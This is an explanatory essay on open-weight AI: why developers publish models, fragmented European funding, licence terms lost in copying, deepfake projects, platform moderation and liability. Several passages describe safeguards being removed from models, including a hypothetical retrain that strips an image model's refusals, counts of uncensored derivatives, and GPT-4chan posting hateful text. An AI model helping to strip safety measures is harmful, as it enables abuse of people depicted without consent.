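One social motive was making AI available in neglected languages. A developer from Masakhane, an African research community, said African universities could not afford to use existing datasets of African languages, so the community built its own. Developers at publicly funded institutions also felt they owed the public something. The German institute Fraunhofer IAIS helped train the model Teuken-7B with 800,000 hours of taxpayer-funded chip time, and its interviewee thought it right to give the model back to the public.

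The developers also described economic motives. SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, wanted a model that understood Thai culture. It also wanted recognition because, as one of its developers said, nobody knows how good a private model is. AI Singapore tries to build models that are "70% complete" so that others can finish them for their own needs without repeating the expensive part. Research groups can also attract staff who might otherwise go to industry.

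Technical motives included curiosity and a wish to check other people's results. Several projects began as attempts to reproduce a closed model such as GPT-3. Hugging Face wanted to show that small models could compete with large ones.

Linåker and colleagues chose established projects that differed from one another, so the interviews show what motives exist but not how common each one is. Interviewees may also have described their own motives generously, though many were candid about wanting jobs, attention and market share. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face.

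Independence matters to several of these projects and increasingly to governments. Fortune reports that after the American order against Fable 5, Britain began to assess how losing access to the leading American models would affect it. Britain has a £500 million fund for its own AI and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. A government in this position wants models that nobody abroad can withdraw. China and the United States also want other countries to build on their models. Both aims favour open release for now, but a country that supplies models may lose interest in releasing them openly once others depend on it.

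### Who benefits from volunteers' work

Volunteers write software, assemble datasets and design tests that anyone may use, including developers of closed models. Linåker and colleagues cite a leaked Google memo whose authors favoured "letting open source work for us" as a way to own the ecosystem. Tan and colleagues worry that volunteers who think they are building something for everyone may be helping to concentrate power.

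Their main example is the coding agent. A volunteer who uses one in its developer's own program often pays for an expensive monthly subscription, but using the same model through an independent open-source program can cost several times as much. Most people therefore use the developer's program, where the company can record how they describe a problem, which answers they reject and how they fix the errors. Volunteers' corrections might then improve OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI's terms forbid them from using those models' answers to develop competing ones.

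Closed companies don't automatically harm anyone by using public work. If a company uses a volunteer's test suite, everyone else can still use it too. The harm is clearer when knowledge stops becoming public. When programmers asked questions on the website Stack Overflow, thousands of others could read the answers. Someone who asks a closed assistant gets a private answer, and only the company can learn from the exchange. Tan and colleagues describe this shift as a concern but do not measure how much closed models gain from it. Their claim that volunteers' work may mainly benefit closed laboratories is therefore plausible but unproven.

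### When motives matter

Nvidia has a financial interest in the claim that open weights spread power, and Anthropic has one in the claim that they are dangerous. Those interests don't settle whether either claim is true. People should judge safety claims by tests and claims about competition by prices, whoever makes them.

A developer's motives help predict whether it will keep publishing its models. A second-placed company may stop when it takes the lead, and a company short of chips may stop when it gets more. A research institute that depends on grants may stop when the money runs out. Supporters who expect open models to restrain the leading companies for decades are assuming that at least one capable developer will always have a reason to publish. When Meta kept its newest model closed in April 2026, Chinese companies were already publishing strong ones.

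Motives also affect what developers disclose. The Ant Group developer complained that DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model but not its data or training software, which would have helped competitors most. Meta released no performance figures for Muse Wonder. Closed developers can be just as selective. Tan and colleagues note that outside researchers often cannot tell whether they are testing the version customers use, and a company can cut off their access. A hospital comparing an open model with a closed one is therefore likely to know least about the facts that would embarrass either developer.

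### What would make releases dependable

A licence that the developer cannot revoke protects people who already have a model. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, while Tan and colleagues point out that Llama's licence says Meta can revoke it. But a licence for an existing model does not oblige anyone to publish the next one.

That would require an enforceable promise from the developer. It could contract with customers or funders to publish each model within, say, a year of launch, unless independent testers found publication too dangerous. It could also deposit the weights with an outside body in advance, so that a new chief executive or a bankruptcy could not prevent the release. Neither the July letter nor Zuckerberg's essay contains such a commitment. Even a strict contract would have gaps, since a company could stop training models or keep its best work in a product the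 contract did not cover.

Public funders can make publication a condition of their money. The National Library of Norway already releases whatever it legally can because the government pays for its work. Such funding would have to continue through several generations of models. If Konwinski is right that frontier models cost billions, Britain's £500 million would probably not pay for even one. Linåker and colleagues warn that agreements with funders and partners can easily restrict openness.

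The companies that profit from free models could pay for them together, as they already do with some software. For example, Meta gave PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, where several companies share responsibility for it. Chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms would have a reason to keep paying as long as they sold products that worked with the models, and no single member could end the project by changing its strategy. These companies would probably want models that sell more chips and cloud services, so a hospital with one small machine might need a public funder to represent its needs.

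## Whether open development fragments effort and values

Funders who want to pay for open models together first have to agree on what to build. Critics say open development works against this by scattering money and talent over hundreds of projects. Their complaint about fragmentation covers four different problems:

- Several teams each pay to train a similar model.
- One project's models or tools don't work with another's.
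- Users' corrections stay where the users made them, so no developer can learn from all of them.
- Groups that disagree about politics or religion each retrain a model to suit their own views.

### Europe's divided computing power

For several years, public funders in Europe supported separate models for different languages: GPT-SW3 for Swedish and neighbouring languages, CroissantLLM for French and English, and Poro for Finnish. Most of the computing time came from national centres and EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. The teams had good reasons to start these projects. The Swedish team, for example, wanted to make up for ChatGPT's weakness in Scandinavian languages. But Tan and colleagues conclude that dividing the public compute among the projects left none with enough to train a leading model.

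European funders have since moved towards joint projects. In December 2025, the OpenEuroLLM consortium became the first AI project to win strategic access to several EuroHPC centres, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). Its grant is more than 10 million chip hours. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 1.6 million hours on an ideal chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real chips are much slower during training, so the whole grant might be enough for one such run. A tenth of the grant would be too little even with ideal chips.

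The consortium's first model, Prelude, is small. It has 9 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion word fragments, according to the Czech report *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* from Lupa.cz. Training took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations by a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per fragment), roughly a tenth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The consortium published the model's weights, training data and code. But it had not trained this version to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and warned against using the model as a chatbot without further work.

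The European Commission then decided to fund only one project through its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (Domyn, 2026).

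Other European teams still train their own models. EuroLLM, another joint project, has a separate grant of 2 million chip hours, according to the University of Edinburgh. The French cloud company OVHcloud trained a small open model on three European supercomputers. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, said the company could not simply rely on "the generosity of certain labs" to keep publishing their models, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Some duplication is useful because EUROPA could fail or choose a bad design, and Europe may have no other public project of that size to fall back on.

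Openness probably didn't cause the original split. Governments divided the money, largely along national lines, and might well have done the same with closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also duplicate each other's training, and none of them can start from another's weights, as open developers can. Linåker and colleagues report that SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, built its Bielik models on Mistral's, and that AI Singapore built on Meta's and Google's.

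### What splitting a budget costs

A language model's prediction errors shrink in a fairly regular way as its developers use more compute. Some of the error is irreducible, because even a perfect model could not always know which word comes next. The rest is reducible, and it tends to fall as a power of compute. Suppose the exponent is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration:

reducible error = constant ÷ compute^0.05

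If ten teams split a compute budget equally, each ends up with about 12% more reducible error (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12) than one team using the whole budget would.

A team that lost nine-tenths of its budget would need ten times its remaining compute to remove that penalty, small as it may sound. A hospital might never notice the difference in a discharge letter. It could matter more in long tasks, such as defending a computer network, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

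The calculation also assumes that the teams use the same methods and learn nothing from each other. If one team finds a way to train twice as efficiently and publishes it, every team's reducible error falls by about 3%. Between three and four such discoveries would make up for the split. One large team might have made the same discoveries, but it might also have settled on a single approach too early. Splitting a budget is therefore most wasteful when the teams use the same methods.

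### Six weeks of attention

Volunteers also divide their effort by moving from one model to the next. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected comments and proposed changes for 1.1 million models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Larger groups usually shrank more sharply, whereas popular open-source software projects tend to last longer. When a newer model came out, people moved to it. Choksi and colleagues compare this to users of ordinary software deserting a project for a hostile rival version every 50 days.

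Such short stays weaken maintenance, because people need time to become trusted maintainers and agree on rules. *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares early and late versions of the written rules of open-source software projects, and finds that the average number of distinct roles rose from 3.46 to 3.95. The increase is small, and projects that write down their rules are probably better organised than most, but few model communities last long enough to develop any roles.

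Outsiders can also contribute less to a model than to a program. They can't fix a fault by editing one line, so most of their proposed changes only improve the documentation. Suppose the hospital finds that its eight-month-old model confuses two drug names. The developer is probably working on a successor, and the people who once discussed the model have left. The hospital can retrain its own copy, but it may find nobody to check the repair or pass it on to other users.

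Comments measure this imperfectly. A model that works well may need little discussion, and many developers talk on Discord or Reddit instead. Some models do keep a community. For example, researchers contributed substantial technical changes to Geneformer, a model for studying genes, and its maintainer answered their questions. The site as a whole had nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three, so people were evidently still interested in open models.

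### Tools that outlast the models

People who change models often keep the same tools. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members especially valued software that works with many models, such as llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers. When updates to such software kept breaking older model files, members backed a common file format, GGUF. One member made KoboldCpp, a separate version of llama.cpp intended to be more stable, so a new version can sometimes reduce incompatibility.

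Members also shared computing power. One published a retrained model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others did and shared the results. But Lee and colleagues found that volunteers spent much of their effort on things the original developers had left out, such as compressed versions and tests of how well those worked. Developers could save them this work by making each model compatible with the common tools on the day of release.

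Tests are easier to share than models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models. EleutherAI accepts outside contributions but keeps the final say, because thousands of users depend on the program and a change could break their work. Foundations can provide a neutral owner for common software, and the Linux Foundation's AI branch also hosts an open model, RWKV. But foundations can't make everyone want the same tool. A Hugging Face developer told Linåker and colleagues that a single shared training program would be nice, but that some people want one ready for commercial use while others want a light one for experiments.

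Feedback is harder to pool, because corrections to discharge letters contain patients' details. Tan and colleagues add that developers who receive such data need extra staff to use it. Projects can instead ask people for feedback directly, as SpeakLeash did when its community gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. A hospital could similarly reproduce the model's typical mistakes in letters about invented patients.

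### Who decides in 14 open projects

The BigScience project tried to coordinate people on a much larger scale. More than 1,000 volunteers from 66 countries and 250 organisations helped make BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. They divided into working groups for data, modelling and other tasks. Hugging Face coordinated the volunteers and had 12 to 45 employees working on the project full time. Its chief scientific officer made the final decisions.

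A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees took a lot of time, and that guiding dozens of people had involved more compromise than agreement. Still, volunteers later took code and techniques from the project to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Choksi and colleagues also found that BLOOM, the project's model, was among those with the most sustained discussion in their data.

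BigScience is one of the 14 projects that Linåker and colleagues studied. They found five ways of running an open model project:

| Who runs it | Examples | Who decides | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's staff | Mostly retrain the model after release |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Ai2's OLMo | The institute, under some influence from partners and donors | Contribute through partnerships, often with contracts |
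| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations | The partners, under a joint agreement | Little before release, unless they are partners |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core team, for the main models and tools | Collect data and run their own side projects |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the last word | Join the working groups |

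In all five, a fairly small group controls the original training. Linåker and colleagues say this is because training is hard to divide. Hundreds of people can write tests independently, but a training run needs one design and one set of machines. Individual projects are therefore not as disorganised as critics suggest, and the harder problem is getting separate projects to cooperate. A neutral go-between can help. A developer at the National Library of Norway said competing organisations had worked together through the library because it could not favour any of them.

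### Many values or many factions

Suppose the hospital serves a large religious minority. It might want a model that explains end-of-life care in terms of that community's beliefs, while a hospital elsewhere wants a secular explanation. A developer making one model for everybody would have to favour one hospital or make the model too vague to help either. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, argue that designers build their own values into a model whether or not they publish the weights. One of their examples is DeepSeek, whose model avoided discussing Tiananmen Square. People who dislike such a choice in an open model can try to retrain the model without having to persuade the developer.

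Variety also lets communities experiment. If one community's model gives teenagers bad advice about mental health, other communities can learn from the mistake, whereas a fault in a universal model would affect everyone at once. Some minorities are also eager to take part in open development. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a multilingual project, and one of its organisers said speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they had seen other models leave their languages out.

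But most retraining does not serve such minorities. Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models tend to drift from supporting many languages to only English, and members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that closed models handled languages other than English better. Joint projects don't automatically solve this either. OpenEuroLLM reports that English, code and mathematics make up about 80% of Prelude's training data, and the consortium's 36 target languages share the rest. These averages are a poor guide to any one community, though, because a good Thai model is no less useful to people in Thailand when thousands of other derivatives support only English.

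Critics can reply that factions have the same freedom as minorities. A political party or a sect could train an assistant on its own writings and give it to every member. The assistant would be available day and night, would tailor its answers to each member's worries, and could always explain why the other side was wrong. LeCun's comparison with a diverse press is less reassuring here, because anyone can buy a rival's newspaper but outsiders cannot see what a private assistant tells its user. Eventually the factions might agree on too few facts to negotiate.

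Training a model to imitate a faction is easy. Choksi and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker retrained on posts from a board of the website 4chan. It reproduced the board's hateful language and, when its maker connected it to the board, wrote thousands of posts there. This example doesn't show that using such a model makes people more extreme. To test that, researchers would need to give some people a model tuned to their own side and similar people a general model, then compare their views after some months.

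Keeping weights closed would not prevent factional models, since a company can sell a closed assistant with a political slant. A single model for everybody would also be dangerous, because whichever faction controlled its developer could influence everyone's answers, and other factions would have good reason to distrust it. Variety therefore seems safer, as long as the models disagree about values, such as how a hospital should explain end-of-life care, and not about facts that people can check, such as drug doses.

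Shared tests could help keep models consistent on facts. SEA-HELM, developed with AI Singapore, already tests models in five languages, including Tamil and Thai, and covers culture and safety as well as language skills. Nobody can force a sect to test its private model, but hospitals and schools can refuse to use models that fail.

### What to share and what to keep separate

Repeatedly training similar large models is the most expensive kind of fragmentation. A programme like EuroHPC can reduce it by giving larger grants to fewer teams, although two or three teams with different methods would probably be safer than one. Incompatible file formats are almost pure waste, and foundations and non-profits can reduce them fairly cheaply by maintaining shared tools. Feedback goes unpooled partly to protect users' privacy, but a public host could collect corrections from people who agreed to share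 them.

Differently tuned models are much of the point of distributing AI. Communities can retrain models themselves because it costs so little, provided that somebody keeps publishing good models to start from. The retrained models would still inherit some of the values of whoever did the original training, so communities have reason to want a say in that training too. Experience from BigScience suggests that giving them one would be slow and involve a lot of compromise.

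## Whether ethical standards survive copying

People who build a model may want to forbid some uses of it, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does with its data. The free software movement rejects such bans. The first of its four freedoms, Freedom 0, lets anyone run a program for any purpose, and the movement's founders oppose even ethical exceptions. Much of open AI inherited this rule, so developers who want their ethical standards to apply to every copy of their models must reject the rule or work around it.

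### The user's freedom and the developer's

Richard Stallman started the Free Software Foundation after he could not repair a printer because he could not edit its software, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022). On this view, the danger comes from makers who control what people do with things they already have. A developer who forbids harmful uses keeps some of that control, however good the reason. For example, if a licence banned medical decision-making, a hospital that used a model to draft discharge letters might break the ban whenever the model suggested a date for the next appointment. The hospital would need a lawyer to find out whether it had.

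Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of the sites where developers share models, describes some odd restrictions. One old software licence requires people to use the program "for Good, not Evil". The licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, forbids users to break Chinese law. A voice-conversion project banned religious and political activities, and in 2023 Hugging Face cited that ban when it removed a model that apparently generated songs in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Hugging Face said the rightsholder had asked for the removal, and it is unclear whether officials had pressured anyone. Many countries would have protected the songs as satire.

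Supporters of restrictions reply that developers have freedoms too. The Ethical Source movement wants developers to have a say in how other people use their work. Employees of closed companies sometimes have that say. For example, when Google's staff objected to supplying the US military with AI that could improve drone strikes, Google decided not to renew the contract. Open-source developers can't stop a use of their work this way, because they have no contract to end.

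*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues that models are often used for purposes far from those their developers had in mind. Similar image models can look for tumours or recognise faces in a crowd, and a developer may know that a model hasn't been tested well enough for one of these uses. Companies' ethical guidelines aren't binding and legislation takes years, but a developer can write a licence restricting the model's use today.

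Both sides discuss the freedom of people who make or use software. When somebody puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, she has usually neither made nor used the software, and she needs a rule that someone will enforce for her.

### Eleven people behind a deepfake tool

A deepfake is a video that replaces one person's likeness with another's. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. They chose to study an open-source deepfake software project because it had taken an unusually clear public stand on ethics. The project's leaders let them recruit interviewees on its chat server, where more than 500 people were often online at once. Eleven people, all men, completed interviews. They included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional video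 makers.

The leaders regretted that they could not control what people did with their software. They blamed its licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Changing the licence would have required consent from many anonymous past contributors. But the leaders had chosen the GPL themselves, including one who complained about the lack of control.

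They had discussed adding a pornography filter or a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against both because anyone could delete the code. They also feared users would move to a copy of the project with no filter and no moderators. One participant was more hopeful. He thought people who want this kind of pornography "just want the end result" and only very good programmers could remove a restriction.

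Many participants thought deepfakes were inevitable because the original face-swapping program, which an anonymous Reddit user had posted, was already everywhere, and rival projects would continue if theirs closed. Others compared themselves to paint manufacturers, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Some thought that spreading deepfakes would protect people by teaching them to distrust video.

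Someone may well have made deepfake software without this project, but it would not necessarily have been as good or as easy to use. The project's leaders were working hard to improve both. Other participants took comfort that convincing fakes were still difficult to make, but they would become easier to make if the leaders succeeded. The technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke asks whether such justifications are "comforting fictions".

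The project did enforce some standards. Its moderators banned people for asking how to make pornography, and its developers refused to help them. The leaders saw no conflict with Freedom 0, since a right to run the software isn't a right to free technical support. People in the project acted partly out of conscience, and several spoke about consent, but they were also under outside pressure. After press reports linked the project to pornography, Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, had put it behind a login page. GitHub made a code of conduct one condition for lifting the restriction.

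The developers set their ethical standards aside when following them interfered with their work. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software to make pornography, but he tried not to look at that because the reports helped him improve the software.

Openness did help with a different kind of harm. A participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed program based on the same face-swapping code. Anyone can check an open program for a hidden miner, but they can't tell from the code how people use the program in private. Widder and colleagues therefore conclude that openness makes developers answerable for faults in a program but not for its misuse.

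This evidence comes from a single project, and people tend to describe their own ethics generously. The researchers picked the project for its public stand, so other deepfake projects probably do less to uphold ethical standards. The project's leaders complained that a rival's page linked to a pornography site, whose forums offered technical support.

### How a licence should follow a model

A use-restricting licence is meant to control how people use a model after it has been copied, which the deepfake developers thought impossible. Copyright normally forbids people to copy someone else's work. The licence permits copying only if people avoid a list of uses and impose the same terms on anyone to whom they pass the model or a derivative. If someone breaks the terms, the owner can sue for breach of contract and for infringement.

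Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that a model's owner has to discover a breach of the license and then go to court or arbitration. A university lab is unlikely to do either. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, the owner may have only the contract to rely on, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Hugging Face therefore lets developers require people to click on an agreement and share their contact details before downloading a model. Courts are more likely to enforce such agreements than terms nobody had to look at, but as of 2023 Hugging Face did not check the contact details.

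These licences are fairly common. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found them on 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 Hugging Face models that had a licence, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. People also used the team's free licence-writing program to create more than 300 of them in 14 months. Bans on disinformation were among the most popular optional terms, while few people chose bans on warfare. McDuff and Contractor both belong to an initiative that promotes use-restricting licences, yet McDuff and colleagues call the tools for checking whether anyone obeys them "severely lacking".

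### How often the terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded any of 9,112 popular models, then compared each model's licence with the licences in the program's files. They judged that 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a program broke the model's terms. In 85% of those cases, a use-restricting licence had been replaced by a permissive one, which allows almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and the author's name.

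The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover the special terms of AI licences, it would be only 3.2%. The 35.5% also doesn't show that anyone did harm. Many of these programs probably contain no copy of the model and fetch it from Hugging Face, where its licence is still displayed. So the figure is better evidence that programmers fail to mention the terms than that users break them.

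Derivative models are harder to excuse, because their makers pass on an altered version of someone else's work. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 of them with the models they came from and found that 15% had a different licence. Google's Gemma licence bans several uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Developers who replaced it most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without these conditions.

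*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., July 2026) follows 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program. In 91,067 of them (39%), material with no declared licence acquired a definite one later in the chain. For example, 1,656 programs use a small language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which carries a permissive licence. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, so their creators may never have given anyone permission to use them. The figure of 91,067 may be somewhat too high, because it treats vague labels such as "other" as no licence. The study also leaves out the roughly 93% of models on Hugging Face that don't declare their training data.

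In the 2025 study, permissive licences survived from dataset to program in 95.1% of the chains that began with one, while each restrictive type survived in less than 7%. The contrast is less striking than it looks, because about nine in ten programs had permissive licences anyway. If programmers never checked where their materials came from and used their favourite licence, permissive terms would appear to survive about 90% of the time.

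Ethical terms seem more likely to be lost in copying through carelessness than through a wish to escape them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that people neglect even the undemanding terms of permissive licences. Of the models labelled with a permissive licence, 95.8% lacked its full text. When a model came with proper notices, fewer than 6% of the programs that used it kept them.

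Better tools might help ethical restrictions survive copying. When a model was built into a program, licences like the GPL survived 39% of the time, compared with 4.2% for AI licences that restrict use. Companies have had software for years that warns programmers about GPL code, but no comparable tool tracks a model's licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. Some of the difference may instead arise because many programmers choose the GPL for their own work anyway.

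### How StarCoder's terms get lost

StarCoder is an open-weight model that writes computer code. Its terms could disappear like this:

1. The developers publish StarCoder on Hugging Face under a use-restricting licence. People have to accept the terms before they can download it.
2. A programmer accepts them, puts a copy of StarCoder on a server, and writes a program that sends it questions.
3. The programmer publishes the program on GitHub, which recommends only licences that allow every use, and picks a permissive one. The program's page doesn't mention StarCoder's terms.
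4. A hospital finds the program, reads its licence and concludes that it may use everything for any purpose. Its staff adapt the program to help choose treatments, although use-restricting licences often forbid medical decision-making.

The hospital never visits StarCoder's page, so it never sees or agrees to the terms. The programmer is probably in breach for not passing them on, but StarCoder's developers would have to find out before they could enforce the terms. The hospital is hypothetical, but Jewitt and colleagues found that 314 of the 321 programs that use StarCoder and declare a licence had dropped StarCoder's restrictions.

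The hospital's lawyers would probably have obeyed the terms if they had seen them, so keeping licences attached to models would do some good. It would do much less to stop someone from making pornography of a neighbour, because a licence is unlikely to deter them.

### What the platforms refuse

Hosting platforms can enforce rules without going to court by deleting a model's page. Hugging Face had no detailed policy in June 2022, when GPT-4chan, the model trained on hateful forum posts, appeared there. The company's chief executive first suggested the model could stay if its maker added warnings and disabled the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff later blocked it completely because they could not find a way to ensure people used it only for research.

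By August 2023, Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, malware, and anything that broke an applicable licence. Gorwa and Veale doubt that the company should enforce every licence a developer writes. They suggest that it recognise only approved licences whose terms someone could realistically enforce. That policy might have kept the model of Xi Jinping singing on the platform.

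In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of clothed women to make them look naked, but several imitations were still on the site in late 2023. GitHub has also removed too much. In 2021 it took down code that demonstrated security flaws in software from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Security researchers publish such code to help people defend themselves, and many were furious. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

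Civitai, a popular site for image models, had little moderation when it opened in late 2022. In 2023 it banned sexual or suggestive images of real people. But it sent a model's images to a human reviewer only if the uploader had labelled the model as showing a real person or a minor, and people with bad intentions had a reason not to use those labels. A 2023 investigation by the news site 404 Media found many pornographic models and many celebrity models on Civitai, which users could easily combine. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading their favourite celebrity models before Civitai could delete them. In 2024 the company began offering private storage that kept deleted models available.

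Civitai had fewer than ten employees in 2023 and depended on pornography for a substantial part of its traffic, so it had neither the staff nor much commercial reason to be strict. Even if a platform is strict, people can move elsewhere. By late 2023, a model-sharing network called Shoggoth already existed, and its makers had designed it so that nobody could remove anything.

### Grok and the power to refuse

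Companies that run closed AI services don't have to worry about copies of their models, but they can still fail to prevent misuse. In early 2026, people used Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. The images came from xAI's own systems, so the company could have refused the requests, but it tightened its restrictions only after a public outcry.

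xAI was slow to use its power to enforce a standard, but one of the deepfake developers wanted a standard and lacked that power. He told Widder and colleagues that apps running on a company's server can filter out nude pictures, because every photo passes through that server, and that he saw no practical way to do this in software people run at home.

Civitai's models are open, but it also lets people generate images on its website, where it can check each one. In November 2023 it extended its rules to everything people generated there. The same month, 404 Media reported that Civitai was letting users offer rewards for models of particular real people.

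| Where someone makes the image | Who can refuse | How to get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A closed service, such as Grok | The company, at every request | Trick the model, or try another service |
| A website that runs open models, such as Civitai's | The website, at every request | Download the model and run it at home |
| A home computer, with a model from Hugging Face or GitHub | The platform, until the download | Find a copy elsewhere |
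| A home computer, with a copy already on it | Nobody outside, though developers can withhold help | Usually no need to |

Openness therefore limits how far anyone can enforce ethical standards, and the people in charge decide how much of that enforcement to attempt. Outside pressure influenced xAI, Civitai and the deepfake project, but each had a reputation to protect or depended on someone else's platform, and neither is true of an anonymous person with a copy at home.

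A strict closed service can probably prevent more of this harm than a strict open platform, but a careless closed service may do more damage than either because it is so easy to use. The difference between the two strict approaches depends on how many people would download and set up a model after a website turned them away. If the hopeful deepfake developer was right that most people want only the end result, platforms could prevent much of the harm by removing the easiest tools, even with the weights still in circulation. To test this, researchers would need to count new images of this kind before and after a large site removes its generator.

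## Who answers when an open model does harm

When platforms fail to stop an abusive image, the person it shows may want it taken down, someone punished and compensation paid. If an open model produced the image, half a dozen people and organisations may have helped make it possible, most of whom have never heard of one another.

### Six hands on one picture

Suppose a laboratory trains a photo-editing model to refuse to undress people, then publishes it. A stranger retrains the model to stop refusing and publishes the result under a pseudonym. A volunteer who compresses hundreds of models to run on ordinary computers compresses this one too. A platform hosts every version. A small firm uses the compressed version in an app that shows customers how they would look in swimwear. One customer uploads a photo of a colleague, gets a realistic nude picture and sends it round the office.

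| | What they could foresee | What they could prevent | Whether the colleague can find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | That somebody would remove the refusals | A good deal, by training on different pictures or keeping the weights | Yes |
| Stranger | Almost exactly what happened | This version of the model | Probably not |
| Volunteer | Little, unless the model's name gave it away | Easy use on ordinary computers, until somebody else compressed it | Perhaps, through an account name |
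| Platform | That some of its models would do this, but not which | Easy downloads, once it knew | Yes |
| Firm | That customers would upload photos of other people | This picture, by checking what the app produced | Usually, unless it hides abroad |
| User | The harm itself | All of it | Yes, since he sent it to people who know him |

The laboratory that released the model could hardly claim to be surprised by its misuse. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also describes the techniques for protecting open models against such modification as immature. Filtering harmful material out of the training data seems to work better than removing what a model has already learned, so the laboratory's best chance to prevent harm came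 long before release.

The stranger knew the most and is the hardest to find. He may also have done the most harm overall, because the user hurt one colleague, while thousands of people may use the stranger's file. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted thousands of derivative models with their safeguards removed and found that copies remain available after the original is deleted.

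### Blame, liability and repair

Everyone in the chain can blame somebody else. The laboratory's model refused such requests, the stranger never met the colleague, and the firm only wanted to sell swimwear. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, even though together they could have avoided it. The problem often arises inside a government department or a company, where the organisation can at least answer for its staff, but no single organisation employs everyone who handles an open model.

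Moral blame depends on what people knew and chose to do. The user deserves most of it here, but that doesn't excuse the others, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide among them. The stranger deserves a good deal too. The volunteer deserves little if his software picks models automatically, and more if the model's name made its purpose clear.

Legal liability depends on what a court can order and against whom. A court can sometimes make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but it may be unable to hold someone liable who is plainly to blame if nobody can identify them.

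A duty to repair the harm can fall on people who did nothing wrong. The volunteer may be blameless if he has never heard of the colleague, but once she writes to him, he ought to delete his copy, because he can do it in a minute and she can't do it at all. The platform should delete its copy too. Open development makes this duty particularly hard to fulfil, since no one else can delete the copies that people already have at home.

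### What the EU's AI Act asks of each of them

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers are exempt from some of these duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence and meet certain transparency conditions. Developers of the most advanced models must still assess and reduce serious risks, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

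The Act presumes that a model poses such "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, so the presumption would not apply to it, although the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risks.

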